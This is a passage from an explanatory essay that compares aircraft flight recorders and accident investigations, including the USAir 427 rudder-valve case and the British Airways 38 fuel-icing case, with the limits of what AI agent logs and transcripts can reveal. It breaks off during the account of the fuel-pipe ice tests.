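# Flight recorders, accident investigation and the limits of AI agent logs

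## What flight recorders keep, how investigators work, and what an agent log holds

A flight recorder is a crash-protected device that stores measurements from an aircraft, or the sound in its cockpit, for investigators to use after an accident. Airliners have carried them since the 1960s, but investigators rarely find the reason for an accident in the recorder alone. People who write about AI safety often cite flight recorders as the model for logging AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. They hope that a good enough log would show why an agent did harm.

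### The Miami accident of September 2026

On 6 September 2026 a Boeing 767 freighter flown by the carrier 21 Air for Amazon ran off the end of Runway 30 at Miami International Airport and struck two vehicles. Five people on the ground died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recovered both flight recorders and published a summary of their contents on 9 September (NTSB, 2026). The cockpit voice recorder (CVR), which stores speech and sounds, had more than two hours of good audio on four channels. The flight data recorder (FDR) had about 54 hours of data covering more than 400 parameters, which are measured quantities such as rudder position.

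On the audio recording, one pilot called for more flap 1 minute 42 seconds before the end, and the other cautioned that they were too fast. The second pilot kept commenting on the speed for the rest of the recording but got no consistent verbal response. Automated voices called out the sink rate, and then "too low terrain" several times. According to the FDR, the nose and right main wheels touched down at a groundspeed of 158 knots, and the left main wheels followed eleven seconds later. At 120 knots the crew released the brakes and pushed the throttles up to go-around thrust, the setting for abandoning a landing and climbing away. Four seconds later the throttles were back at idle and the brakes were on again. The data did not indicate that the speed brakes (panels on the wings that reduce lift and add drag) or the thrust reversers ever deployed.

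That is a lot to know after three days, and nearly all of it concerns what happened and when. The timing was still provisional, since the NTSB warned that it had not precisely synchronised the two recorders. The audio has a pilot calling for a go-around 15 seconds before the end, and the data show the throttles moving at the same point, but an error of a second or two would be enough to hide which came first.

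Why the speed brakes did not deploy is even harder to interpret. The obvious explanation is that the crew failed to use them. Travel Extra's *NTSB reveals Air Boeing 767 crew attempted go-around before over-running Miami runway* suggested that the awkward landing may have kept the automatic devices from activating, since the left wheels were still in the air. That would account for the first eleven seconds on the runway, but not as easily for the next four, before the go-around attempt. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy declined to characterise the findings until investigators had completed a study of the aircraft's performance, according to *NTSB Data*, a report by Ryan (2026) for the trade site AVweb.

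Outside experts were quicker to suggest explanations. In NPR's *A pilot of the Amazon cargo plane in Miami crash warned*, a former airline pilot saw a lack of teamwork, and a former Transportation Department official wondered whether a junior pilot had given the warnings without pressing them. The update did not say who gave the warnings, but the NTSB's preliminary report of 1 October identified the first officer, according to Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*. It is still unclear why the captain did not respond consistently.

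The October report also included a finding that the aircraft's own recorders could not have established. *Federal report says pilots weren't warned about wind* (Lieb, 2026, Associated Press) reports that the controller cleared the freighter to land without mentioning the wind, four minutes after giving a wind advisory to another flight on a different frequency. A cockpit recording can show that nobody mentioned wind, but to recognise that as an omission, investigators needed the other transmission, the airport's weather observations and the federal order that requires controllers to state the wind when there is a tailwind.

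John Goglia, a former member of the NTSB, told Lieb that the omission was significant but "in and of itself, would not have caused a crash". The airport recorded wind from 190 degrees at 17 knots, gusting to 26. On a runway facing about 300 degrees, that meant a surface tailwind of roughly six knots, or nine in the gusts, and a stronger crosswind. The aircraft crossed the runway threshold at about 177 knots. The preliminary report gave no cause, and the full investigation could take more than a year.

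### What each recorder stores

The FDR sits in a bright orange case, usually in the tail, where it is most likely to survive a crash. The protection standard requires it to withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and temperatures above 1,000 °C. The recorder samples most parameters between once and several times a second and overwrites the oldest data, typically after about 25 hours, though the Miami unit held twice that. After decades of additions, US rules now require at least 88 parameters on newer airliners, including the time, engine values, and the positions of the pilots' controls and the surfaces they move.

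The CVR records sound from the crew's microphones and from one in the cockpit ceiling. Early units kept 30 minutes and later ones two hours. Europe now requires 25 hours on new large airliners, and in 2024 the US Congress ordered a move to the same length. Length matters because the device keeps recording over its oldest audio while it has power. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, the crew landed safely, but nobody cut the power to the recorder in time, and it recorded over the sound of the event.

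Many airliners also carry a quick access recorder (QAR), which airlines use to monitor their flights routinely. It can record over 2,000 parameters, often at higher rates than the FDR, but it has no crash protection and regulators generally do not require it. Some QARs have still survived crashes, including the one on a British European Airways Trident that crashed at Staines in 1972. Its data helped investigators work out that the crew had retracted the droops, the lift devices on the front of the wings, too early and at too low a speed. After the elevator on a British Airways 747 moved without a command, data from the aircraft's QAR led Boeing to redesign a valve.

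All the data recorders store speeds and angles as encoded whole numbers. An acquisition unit samples each sensor's signal at fixed moments, converts each sample to a number and places it in an assigned slot of a repeating frame. In a common format, each slot has 12 binary digits, so it can hold a value from 0 to 4,095. Each second of data begins with a known pattern. To recover a measurement, an analyst finds these patterns, counts along to the right slot and applies a conversion formula from that aircraft's documents.

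If a control surface moves between −30 and +30 degrees, the scale is linear and the slot holds 2,730, the angle is −30 + 2,730 × 60 ÷ 4,095, or exactly 10 degrees. An analyst who used the documents for a similar aircraft, whose sensor spans −25 to +25 degrees, would get about 8.3 degrees from the same number and could not detect the mistake from the data. Other parameters need a curve or a table, and a simple on-or-off state takes a single digit. No formula can correct the stored number if the sensor measured wrongly, which it may have, or recover a movement that the samples missed. A surface sampled twice a second can move and return between two samples.

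### An investigation under Annex 13

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation of 1944 sets the international rules for accident investigation. SKYbrary's *Introduction to Accident Investigation* reproduces its statement that the sole objective is to prevent accidents and that "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Courts can still deal with liability in their own proceedings. This separation is useful because a mechanic or pilot who expects the investigator to assign fault has a reason to say less.

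The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each appoint a representative. Those countries must promptly hand over relevant information about the aircraft and its crew, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, a summary from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. A country that lost many citizens can send an expert with narrower rights, which Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* lists as visiting the scene, seeing the facts that the lead country releases and receiving the final report.

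NTSB's *Aviation Engineering Investigator Roles*, a set of slides, lists twelve specialist groups in the investigation of the Colgan Air accident near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009. Two of the groups worked on the two recorders. The other ten covered aircraft systems, structures, engines, flight operations and human performance, survival and rescue, weather, a pipeline, air traffic control, aircraft performance, and maintenance records. Canada and Britain also sent representatives, with advisers from the manufacturers, because the aircraft was Canadian-built and had British propellers.

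The NTSB has about 400 staff to cover some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year and another 500 in other modes of transport, according to its page *The Party System*. It therefore designates outside organisations as parties, which lend their experts to the groups. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, is a party by law, and the NTSB chooses the others for their expertise. For the midair collision at Washington in January 2025, it invited the US Army, the airline, the helicopter's manufacturer Sikorsky, an engine maker and several unions, among others.

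The obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the company that knows the aircraft best may also have the most to lose from the findings. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a study of the NTSB, judged that the system works well under most circumstances despite "inherent conflicts of interest" that could damage an investigation's integrity, or appear to. The NTSB's main protections are that it leads the investigation, bars parties' lawyers and insurers from taking part, and decides the probable cause itself. Parties may submit proposed findings, but they do not vote.

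### Six kinds of evidence

Besides recorders, investigators use evidence from wreckage, maintenance and design records, interviews, tests and simulation. The Miami speed brakes illustrate what each could add.

The FDR data gave no sign that they deployed. The wreckage might preserve the position of the cockpit lever and of the mechanisms in the wing, if someone documents them quickly. In its slides on the Colgan accident, the NTSB warns that gauge readings degrade, switches get moved and metal corrodes. Maintenance records would show whether mechanics had recently worked on the system, and design records would list the exact conditions for automatic deployment. Interviews could establish whether the pilots believed they had armed the system. Memory is unreliable and both pilots have careers at stake, so Homendy said investigators would compare the crew's accounts with company records.

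Investigators test a part to find out whether it can fail in the way they suspect. They may run it on a bench, or travel to a manufacturer to take an engine apart, as the NTSB describes in its account of how its teams work. They use simulation to check whether the suspected failure would have produced the data on the recorder. In a case like Miami, engineers can use the recorded speeds, the wind, the aircraft's weight and the state of the runway to calculate where the aircraft would have stopped with the speed brakes extended.

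Investigators do not collect evidence in a fixed order. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* notes that the phases overlap, and that investigators may go back to the manufacturer for more data after analyzing what they have on an engine. A recorder is often most useful for narrowing down what to look for in the wreckage and whom to ask about it.

### Agents, transcripts and logs

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. It is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Suppose a company tells its AI travel agent to book a refundable hotel room in Lyon for two nights. The model receives the instruction and a description of the tools it may use. It then writes a tool call, which is a request to another program, in this case to search for hotels. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the model's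 input, and the model writes its next call. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

The step-by-step record of this run is called a transcript. It contains the tool calls and their results, and sometimes the chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning, before it answers or acts. Some AI companies withhold the chain of thought from customers or supply only a summary. A full version is useful evidence of how the model arrived at an action, but investigators cannot assume that it is a complete or accurate account of the underlying computation.

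An input-output log contains less. It records what went into the agent and what came out, but not what happened in between. For the Lyon booking, it might hold the instruction and the confirmation. It leaves out the agent's internal state, meaning whatever determines its next action but does not appear in its inputs and outputs, such as notes kept in memory from an earlier job. Engineers call a system that they know only by its inputs and outputs a black box. An agent with only an input-output log is a black box in this sense, which makes the popular name for a flight recorder confusing here. Besides the pilots' control inputs and the aircraft's response, a modern FDR also records the state of some of the machinery in between, such as which mode the autopilot was in.

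Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, which can leave an even less detailed record. In April 2025, Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common format for such exchanges, and two months later handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Under A2A, an agent publishes a machine-readable card that describes its skills and how to reach it, and another agent sends it a request. The receiving agent can open a task that has its own identifier, report whether the work is in progress, finished or waiting for more information, and return the result.

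A2A is designed to let agents cooperate without revealing their reasoning, plans or tools. This is sensible because the agents may come from rival companies that want to protect their methods, and they may have little in common internally. But if the travel agent hands the Lyon booking to a hotel company's agent, the travel company sees only the request, the status reports and the reply. That step is an opaque hop, a step in a chain of agents that another company runs and where others see only what went in and what came back. The hotel company may keep a full transcript, but A2A does not require it to share one.

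### A record of events and a causal finding

Suppose the room turns out to be non-refundable. The travel company's log can prove that its agent asked for a refundable room and that the reply confirmed a different one. This record of events may be all the company needs to get its money back, but it does not explain the error. The hotel agent may have misread the request, a booking page may have mislabelled the room, or the hotel company may have instructed its agent to favour non-refundable rates. These causes need different fixes, but they would all leave the same entries in the travel company's log.

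A causal finding is a conclusion about why something happened that the evidence supports over rival explanations. More recording helps investigators reach one only if the recorded evidence would have been different had a rival explanation been true. Ten more hours of cockpit audio from Miami would help little with the question of the speed brakes, but one measurement of the lever's position might help a lot. The same problem delayed investigators for years after two Boeing 737 accidents in the 1990s, United 585 and USAir 427, because the recorded motion was consistent with both a pilot pressing the rudder pedal and a fault in the rudder's hydraulics.

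## United 585 and USAir 427: recorded motion that fitted two causes

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines Flight 585, a Boeing 737, was turning towards the runway at Colorado Springs when it swung and rolled to the right, pitched nose-down and hit the ground about ten seconds later. All 25 people aboard died. The flight data recorder had stored five parameters: altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and the times when a pilot pressed the radio transmit button. It had no measurements of pitch, roll, engine thrust, the cockpit controls or the surfaces they move.

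Investigators suspected the rudder, the hinged panel on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. In the week before the accident, pilots had twice reported that this aircraft's rudder moved without a command. Mechanics had replaced parts of the yaw damper, a device that makes small automatic rudder corrections. But fire had damaged the rudder's hydraulic unit too badly for investigators to test it in operation, and the pilots should have been able to counter the faults found in the system easily.

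Investigators also suspected the wind. Strong gusts were blowing off the mountains, in conditions that can produce a rotor, a tube of spinning air that might roll an aircraft over. But to cause extreme difficulty in a 737, a rotor would have had to spin about ten times as fast as the typical rotor that weather scientists estimated for that day. The FDR also recorded none of the altitude and airspeed disturbances that other aircraft had recorded in similar encounters. In December 1992 the NTSB announced that it "could not identify conclusive evidence to explain the loss". The NTSB repeated the statement in *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427, Boeing 737-300, N513AU* (1999), its report on the accident that reopened the question.

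### Pittsburgh, September 1994

On 8 September 1994, USAir Flight 427, another 737, was approaching Pittsburgh in smooth air at 6,000 feet and 190 knots. The first officer was flying, with the autopilot on. At about 19:02:57 the aircraft flew into the wake of a Boeing 727 that had passed the same spot 69 seconds earlier. Its left bank steepened from 8 degrees to about 20, eased to 15, and then increased again as the nose swung left by at least 5 degrees per second. By 19:03:08 the aircraft had stalled, meaning the air no longer flowed smoothly enough over the wings to hold it up. It hit a wooded hillside 15 seconds later, killing all 132 people aboard.

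This FDR stored 13 parameters, although people usually call it an 11-parameter recorder because the rules would have required only 11. Investigators now had pitch, roll and the fore-and-aft position of the control column, but still no measurement of the control wheel, rudder pedals or rudder. The FDR recorded heading only once a second.

FAA test pilots tried a series of failures in a Boeing engineering simulator, including a loss of engine power, a thrust reverser deploying on one side and a fault in the flaps. Only a rudder hardover, in which the rudder moves as far as it can and stays there, produced motion broadly like the recording. The airline, Boeing and the pilots' union all came to accept that the rudder had gone fully left, but they disagreed about what had moved it.

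### One rudder movement, two explanations

One possibility was that the first officer, startled by the wake, had pressed the left pedal and kept pressing it. The other was that he had pressed the right pedal, as a pilot would to stop the nose swinging left, and a valve in the rudder's hydraulic unit had reversed his command.

Either cause would have moved the aircraft in much the same way. A rudder held to the left swings the nose left, the right wing then generates more lift than the left one, and the aircraft rolls left. Pilots can normally stop the roll by turning the control wheel to the right. Flight tests in September 1995 showed that, in a 737-300 with USAir 427's flap setting and a similar weight, even turning the wheel fully could not stop the roll at 187 knots or below. Investigators called this speed the crossover airspeed. USAir 427 was flying about three knots above it when the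 trouble began, and the crew raised the crossover airspeed by pulling back on the column to hold altitude.

| | A pilot holds left rudder | The valve reverses a right command |
|---|---|---|
| Heading (recorded) | Swings left | Swings left |
| Roll (recorded) | Left | Left |
| Rudder position (not recorded) | Fully left | Fully left |
| Pedal position (not recorded) | Left pedal forward | Left pedal forward, after the rudder drives the pedals back |
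| Pilot's force on the pedals (not recorded) | On the left pedal | On the right pedal |

Recording pedal position might not have been enough to tell the two causes apart. The pedals and the rudder are mechanically connected, so a rudder that moves the wrong way pushes the pedal back against the pilot's foot. A position sensor would have caught the first push to the right only if it sampled at the right moment. After that, the pedals would have been in the same place in both cases. A record of how hard the pilot was pushing on each pedal would have distinguished the two explanations directly.

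### Working back from the flight path

Without a record of the rudder's position, Boeing's engineers estimated it by kinematics, calculating the forces on the aircraft from its motion. They drew a smooth curve through the recorded headings and calculated how fast the heading was changing, then how fast that rate was changing. From this angular acceleration, they used Newton's laws to calculate the total turning force on the aircraft. They then subtracted the turning force caused by the wake and by the rest of the aircraft, which left the part due to the rudder. A model of the 737 converted that part into a rudder angle.

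Small errors in heading cause large errors in this calculation. Suppose three headings, taken a second apart, are 100, 95 and 89 degrees. The nose turned 5 degrees in the first second and 6 in the next, so the acceleration was about 1 degree per second squared. If the middle reading should have been 95.5, the turns were 4.5 and 6.5 degrees, and the acceleration was about 2, twice the first estimate. With only one heading a second, an analyst can also draw several reasonable curves through the same points, and each implies different rudder movements.

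The NTSB therefore preferred to work forwards. Its engineers assumed a set of control movements, simulated the flight, compared the result with the FDR data, adjusted the assumptions and ran the simulation again. In their best match, the rudder went left at about 19:03:00 and stayed at its limit, about 12.5 degrees at that speed. In Boeing's version, which started from the same recorded headings, the rudder went about 12 degrees left slightly earlier, came back to about 3 degrees and then went hard left again.

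The simulations were strong evidence that the rudder had moved, and roughly when, but much weaker evidence of why. The NTSB could match the recorded flight with a pilot pushing at 400 pounds and easing to 200, and also with a push of only about 70 pounds. Its engineers had also reduced the rolling force in their model of the wake, because the original implied that the first officer had turned the wheel all the way, which they considered an excessive response. The change may well have been right, but it built a judgement about how pilots behave into the simulation. Boeing concluded that three mechanical failures and one set of pilot inputs could all "potentially fit a kinematic analysis".

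### Flying through the wake

If a pilot had held the rudder over, the wake had presumably startled him. In September and October 1995, investigators flew a 737 into the wake of a 727 about 150 times near Atlantic City, New Jersey. The 727 trailed smoke from its wing tips so the pilots could see the wake. The pilots approached it at different angles, with the autopilot on and off, and aimed particular parts of the 737 at it.

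The wake could roll the 737 by up to 30 degrees if nobody touched the controls, but it tended to push the aircraft out within a few seconds. When it struck the tail fin directly, it also swung the nose more than Boeing's model had predicted, and Boeing corrected the model. The test pilots called the encounters routine, but they had known what was coming, and they acknowledged that the wake might startle a crew on a quiet approach. Boeing's test pilot testified that nothing he had felt would prompt a pilot to apply full rudder and hold it.

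That testimony counts against the pilot explanation, and so does some of the wreckage. The broken cables and pulleys of the roll controls indicated that someone was turning the wheel to the right when the aircraft hit the ground. Boeing's version therefore required the crew to fight the left roll with the wheel while causing it with another control, for more than 20 seconds. Pilots could make that mistake, but they would be unlikely to continue it for so long.

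### Testing the valve

The valve explanation required a fault that nobody could see. In the 737's rudder unit, a valve directs hydraulic fluid to one side or the other of a piston that moves the rudder. Inside the valve, a thin rod called the primary slide moves within a sleeve called the secondary slide, which moves within a fixed housing. When a pilot presses a pedal, levers move the primary slide first and the secondary slide only if the rudder needs more fluid to keep up. In the unit from USAir 427, the gap between the sleeve and the housing was 0.00013 inches, about a twentieth of the width of a human hair.

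The designers had made the valve so that if the sleeve jammed to one side, the rod could move the other way and cancel its effect. A ground check of another United 737 in July 1992 had already shown that some valves could reverse the rudder if the rod jammed to the sleeve, but the dimensions of United 585's valve ruled out that particular failure.

Investigators tried to jam the USAir valve by letting fine dirt settle in it, adding gas to the fluid and applying loads to the piston like those from a wake, but it never jammed. In another valve assembly, they placed chips of metal, rubber and plastic in the openings to see whether the slides could cut through them. The slides sheared nearly all of them. A hardened steel chip jammed the rod but left a visible mark, and a similar jam in the accident valve should have left one too.

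In August 1996, investigators got a different result when they chilled the USAir unit to about −40 °C and pumped in fluid at 77 °C. On the fourth command, the input lever stuck in the full left position for about five seconds. A new unit worked normally under the same conditions. They repeated the test that October with better instruments, and the fluid flow indicated that the sleeve had briefly jammed to the housing while the rod travelled too far. When they took the valve apart, they found no marks from the jams, and it still passed the manufacturer's acceptance test.

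Nobody saw the rudder mechanism reverse during those tests, but Boeing's engineers worked out from the data that it could. They modified a new unit to hold the sleeve off-centre and then applied a full command. The levers inside the unit bent slightly, which let the rod slide past its intended stop and send fluid to the wrong side of the piston. The NTSB then compared three units by jamming their sleeves with a tool. In the direction that commands left rudder, a new unit stalled or reversed when the sleeve was jammed 38 percent of the way from neutral to its limit, while the USAir unit did so at only 12 percent.

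In June 1997, investigators tested the rudder pedals of a parked 737 with the same kind of artificial jam. The pedals often worked normally when pushed slowly, but when an investigator pushed one hard, it moved back against their foot, and pushing harder did not stop it. One investigator wrote that the motion was "unrelenting". With a moderate jam, the pedals returned to neutral as soon as the person stopped pushing, but a pilot in a diving aircraft is unlikely to stop.

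This showed that the failure was possible, but the temperatures that triggered it were unrealistic. The valve had jammed when the fluid was up to 100 °C hotter than the housing. On a test flight in December 1996, Boeing measured differences of about 7 °C or less. The unit also worked normally in tests that simulated an overheated hydraulic system. The FAA maintained in 1998 that there was no evidence that a reversal had ever occurred in service. The NTSB never established what would have jammed the valve over Pittsburgh.

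### Listening to the cockpit

The CVR recording from USAir 427 had excellent sound, but the crew never said which pedal anyone was pressing, so investigators looked for other clues in the recording.

Investigators first examined three thumps recorded within a second at the start of the upset. They struck a similar aircraft with a rubber mallet and found that each blow reached the microphone twice, first through the metal and then through the air. The delay between the two gave the distance to the source, which placed the thumps 12 to 16 feet behind the cockpit microphone, around the first rows of seats. The thumps did not sound like the mallet blows, but they did sound like some of the recordings from the wake flights, which made it unlikely that the crew had heard something break.

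The engines also became about 30 percent louder twice during the upset, and their speed did not account for it. Investigators did not find this increase in the wake recordings they sampled. It did occur in flight tests with large rudder movements, and a rapid movement to 14 degrees matched it most closely. The sound was useful evidence because it did not depend on the FDR's sparse headings. However, the first recorded increase came nearly two seconds before the rudder moved in the NTSB's best simulation.

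Three outside specialists, from a Russian air safety body, the US Navy and NASA, studied the pilots' voices and breathing. The pitch of the captain's voice had risen 47 percent by the time he declared an emergency, but he and the first officer both sounded alert and neither seemed incapacitated. On the first officer's microphone, the specialists found a soft grunt just after 19:03:00, a louder one about a second later, and then a heavy breath out. Two of them thought these sounds could indicate strong physical effort, which fits a pilot struggling with a pedal that pushes back better than one pressing a pedal that gives way. This isn't proof, because the first officer might have been straining at the wheel, and none of the three could tell which control he was using.

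The same methods revealed less about United 585. The recording was poor, and the pilots were changing the engine power almost constantly, so investigators could not detect the change in engine noise they had found on USAir 427.

### Eastwind 517

On 9 June 1996, during the USAir investigation, another 737, Eastwind Airlines Flight 517, swung and rolled to the right while descending towards Richmond, Virginia. But it was flying at about 250 knots, and the captain managed to control it. All 53 people aboard landed unhurt, so investigators could ask the pilots what had happened.

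The captain said he had felt a bump on the right pedal shortly before the upset. When the nose swung right, he "stood pretty hard on the pedal" on the left side, but it felt stiffer than usual and did not seem to work. The first officer saw him standing on the left rudder. The crew switched off the yaw damper as part of the emergency checklist, and after several seconds the aircraft flew normally again.

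This pilot could say which pedal he had pressed, which was evidence that both accidents lacked. The recorders could not confirm his account, because the FDR recorded only 11 parameters, again without the rudder or pedals, and the CVR had recorded over the event before anyone stopped it.

A yaw damper fault was a more ordinary possible cause. Someone had adjusted the damper incorrectly, so that it could move the rudder further right than left, and damaged wiring could have given it a false command. Less than two weeks after the incident, the captain joined test flights in the same aircraft. The test pilots first simulated a yaw damper fault. They then held the rudder against a trim setting and released the pedals, which let it jump 6 degrees to the right. The captain said this "was more like it", but that the rudder had been stiffer and less effective on the night of the incident. The yaw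 damper could move the rudder only about 3.7 degrees to the right in flight, while the NTSB's best simulation required about 6.5 degrees.

Boeing proposed that a yaw damper fault had suddenly cleared, swinging the nose left, and that the captain had pressed the right pedal in response. Boeing acknowledged that the captain's report differed on the direction of his pedal command and included no swing to the left, but said these were the only significant discrepancies. They are rather large, because the dispute is about which pedal he pressed.

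His memory was not perfect, however. Five days after the incident he estimated that the aircraft had banked 25 to 30 degrees, while the FDR recorded no more than about 15. He also said at first that he had moved the pedal three or four inches, but two years later he said it had moved no more than one or two. A pilot can more easily misjudge a distance or an angle than forget which leg he was standing on, and the first officer supported him on that key point.

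### "Most likely"

AVweb's *USAir 427* summarises the conclusions that the main parties submitted in 1997. The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, believed that the sleeve had jammed and the rod had travelled too far, and pointed out that some jams leave no marks. US Airways, formerly USAir, also blamed an uncommanded movement or reversal of the rudder, and added that Boeing had never told airlines about the crossover airspeed. Boeing argued that neither the aircraft nor the crew had been proved with certainty to be at fault, that a mistaken pedal input was plausible, and that there was too little evidence to name a probable cause for the rudder's movement.

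Each party reached the conclusion least damaging to itself, though that does not make any of them wrong. Part of Boeing's argument was that the NTSB had declined to name a cause for United 585 without conclusive evidence and should apply the same standard to USAir 427.

The NTSB adopted its report on 24 March 1999, after what was then the longest aviation investigation in its history. It determined that the rudder had "most likely deflected in a direction opposite to that commanded by the pilots", because the sleeve had jammed to the housing and the rod had travelled too far. The NTSB rejected the idea that the crew had held full left rudder until impact, and concluded that the valve could jam "without leaving any obvious physical evidence".

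The finding that a jam need not leave a trace answered Boeing's strongest objection, because it meant that a clean valve was no evidence against a jam. But it also meant that no examination of the valve could confirm one. The case had to rest on other evidence: a failure that engineers could reproduce, a pilot error that was hard to believe, the sounds from the cockpit and the Eastwind captain's account. Together these make the valve a much better explanation than pilot error, and "most likely" seems about the right strength for that conclusion.

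The NTSB applied the same words to Eastwind 517 and United 585, although the evidence for United 585 was weaker. Its engineers could match United 585's recorded motion with no rudder movement if they assumed a sustained rolling force to the right from the wind or the control wheel. Boeing had proposed a new kind of rotor that also fitted, but it had to reach about 1.8 radians per second by the time of impact. Scientists who measured rotors near Colorado Springs in 1997 found none faster than 0.05 radians per second, and allowing for the stronger winds on the day of the accident would raise that only to about 0.15. The NTSB judged a rotor very unlikely, and in 2001, ten years after the accident, its revised report on United 585 named a rudder reversal as the most likely cause.

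### Roselawn, and why to record both command and response

On 31 October 1994, less than eight weeks after the Pittsburgh accident, an American Eagle ATR-72 was circling over Roselawn, Indiana, waiting to land at Chicago. It rolled to the right and dived into the ground, killing all 68 people aboard. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), a letter to the FAA, the aircraft's FDR had stored 98 parameters, and investigators identified the key events within hours of receiving the recorder.

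As the aircraft descended through 9,400 feet, its flaps began to retract and its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, increased. When the angle reached 5 degrees, the autopilot disconnected. Within a quarter of a second, the ailerons, the hinged wing panels that roll the aircraft, moved almost as far as they could. They moved back when the angle fell below 5 degrees and deflected again when it rose back to 5 degrees. Within days, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations to the FAA.

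Investigators therefore did not have to spend years working out what the control surfaces had done, as they had at Pittsburgh. They still did not know why the ailerons had moved, because no sensor had measured the ice on the wings. That December, they flew an ATR-72 behind an Air Force tanker that sprayed it with water in freezing air. Large droplets formed a ridge of ice behind the inflatable strips that clear ice from the front of the wing. Further tests showed that such a ridge alone could disturb the airflow enough to pull the ailerons over. Weather data indicated large droplets where the aircraft had been circling, and records of earlier ATR incidents showed similar behaviour. In July 1996 the NTSB attributed the loss of control to such a ridge.

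Two other incidents in the letter illustrate what the 737 recorders lacked. In February 1994, both engines of a Saab 340 failed over Louisiana after its propellers spun too fast. The FDR had recorded the positions of the power levers as well as the propeller speeds, and the levers had moved into a range that the flight manual prohibits in the air. Investigators could therefore attribute the overspeed to the crew's command and rule out a propeller fault. On the British Airways 747 whose elevator moved without a command, the FDR had recorded both the control column and the elevators, so investigators could see that the pilot had not caused the movement.

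The FAA's rules at the time allowed most airliners to record either the cockpit control or the control surface, if one could be calculated from the other. That calculation assumes that the connection between them is working, which is what investigators need to check. If a valve reverses the pilot's command, a rudder position calculated from the pedals will be wrong, and so will a pedal command calculated from the rudder.

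The NTSB therefore argued that recorders should store both the commands to the control surfaces and the surfaces' movements. A surface can move without a command, as the ailerons did at Roselawn, or fail to respond to one. A moving surface can also move the control in the cockpit, so investigators need to know which moved first. An AI agent's log can have the same gap if it records the action but not the instruction that led to it.

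By 1999 the NTSB also wanted 737s to record how hard pilots pushed on the pedals and what the yaw damper commanded. The FAA had by then ordered a smaller upgrade, with a deadline in 2001. In February 1999, a month before the final report, the rudder of a Metrojet 737 moved for no apparent reason. That aircraft already had the redesigned valve, but according to the NTSB, the airline did not plan to upgrade the aircraft's flight recorder for another two years.

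## British Airways 38: a good recording that did not contain the cause

On 17 January 2008, British Airways Flight 38, a Boeing 777 from Beijing, was a minute from landing at London Heathrow when its engines stopped delivering the thrust commanded by the autothrottle, the automatic power control. The right engine lost power at about 720 feet and the left one seven seconds later. Neither shut down, but pushing the thrust levers fully forward made no difference. The aircraft hit the grass about 330 metres short of the paved runway. One of the 152 people aboard broke a leg, and nobody died.

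The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) therefore had a largely intact aircraft, a surviving crew, many witnesses and plenty of data. Even so, AAIB inspectors Sleight and Carter (2010) concluded in *Report on the accident to Boeing 777-236ER, G-YMMM, at London Heathrow Airport* that they could not have identified the most likely cause without extensive testing.

### What the recorders established

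The FDR and the quick access recorder (QAR) together stored just over 1,400 parameters, compared with 13 on USAir 427. These included the thrust commanded and the engines' response. The QAR also recorded the position of each engine's fuel metering valve, which controls how much fuel reaches the burners. The FDR did not, because no rule required it.

In the final minutes, the autothrottle commanded four increases in thrust as the wind changed. The engines responded normally to the first three. On the fourth, the right engine's fuel flow rose to 8,300 pounds per hour and then fell. The engine's control computer opened the metering valve fully, but the flow did not recover. The same thing then happened in the left engine. With its valve fully open, each engine should have received more than 38,000 pounds per hour, but the right was getting about 6,000 and the left about 5,000.

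The valves had opened as commanded, so something upstream was restricting the fuel flow. Investigators used the recordings and some tests to rule out most of the ordinary explanations.

| Possible cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Empty tanks | The FDR showed 10,500 kg of fuel left |
| A closed shut-off valve | The FDR showed the valves open throughout the flight |
| Failed pumps in the tanks | The pumps' low-pressure warnings never activated |
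| A fault in the engine controls | The QAR showed the metering valves opening correctly |
| Radio interference | More sensitive systems behaved normally, and strong signals did not move the shut-off valve in a laboratory |
| Fuel turning to wax in the cold | The fuel fell to −34 °C, but samples showed no wax above −57 °C |
| Air in the fuel | In tests, air caused much larger swings in pressure and flow than the flight data showed |

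The aircraft's software held about 45 seconds of data in temporary memory before sending it to the QAR, and those seconds were lost when emergency crews disconnected the battery. The stored record ended shortly after the left engine's valve opened. If the engines had failed a few seconds later, investigators would not have had the valve data.

### A blockage that left almost no trace

The one useful clue in the wreckage was fresh cavitation marks on both engines' high-pressure fuel pumps. Cavitation occurs when bubbles form in a liquid at low pressure and damage nearby surfaces as they collapse. The manufacturer had rarely seen such marks at the pump outlets, but an earlier test with very low inlet pressure had produced almost identical ones. The marks placed the blockage somewhere between the tank pumps and the high-pressure pumps. Nine days after the accident, investigators put a camera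 through the aircraft's fuel pipes and found no obstruction.

Ice could explain both the blockage and its disappearance. The fuel was at −22 °C when the engines lost power, while the air at Heathrow was 10 °C. But the aircraft had no sensor for ice in its fuel pipes. It had a temperature probe in one wing tank, and water detectors that reported only on the ground and needed tens of litres of water to trigger.

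A flight recorder holds only what its designers thought to measure, and the people who designed and certified the 777 had not recognised this danger. An unforeseen cause is therefore especially likely to be missing from the record, however many parameters the recorder measures.

The engine oil data contained some indirect evidence of ice. Before fuel reaches the high-pressure pump, it flows through a heat exchanger, a bundle of more than 1,000 thin tubes surrounded by hot oil. Heat passes from the oil to the fuel. If ice covered the ends of the tubes, the oil would get hotter and thinner, and its pressure would fall. The right engine's oil pressure started to fall during the last acceleration, when it should have risen, but this is based on only a few readings. The QAR data ended too soon to show whether the left engine's oil pressure also fell.

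### Growing ice in fuel pipes

Boeing built a test rig that eventually included most of the right-hand fuel pipes from the accident aircraft. Investigators wanted to know whether ordinary fuel could leave enough ice in the pipes, whether that ice could come loose all at once, and whether it could then block the heat exchanger.

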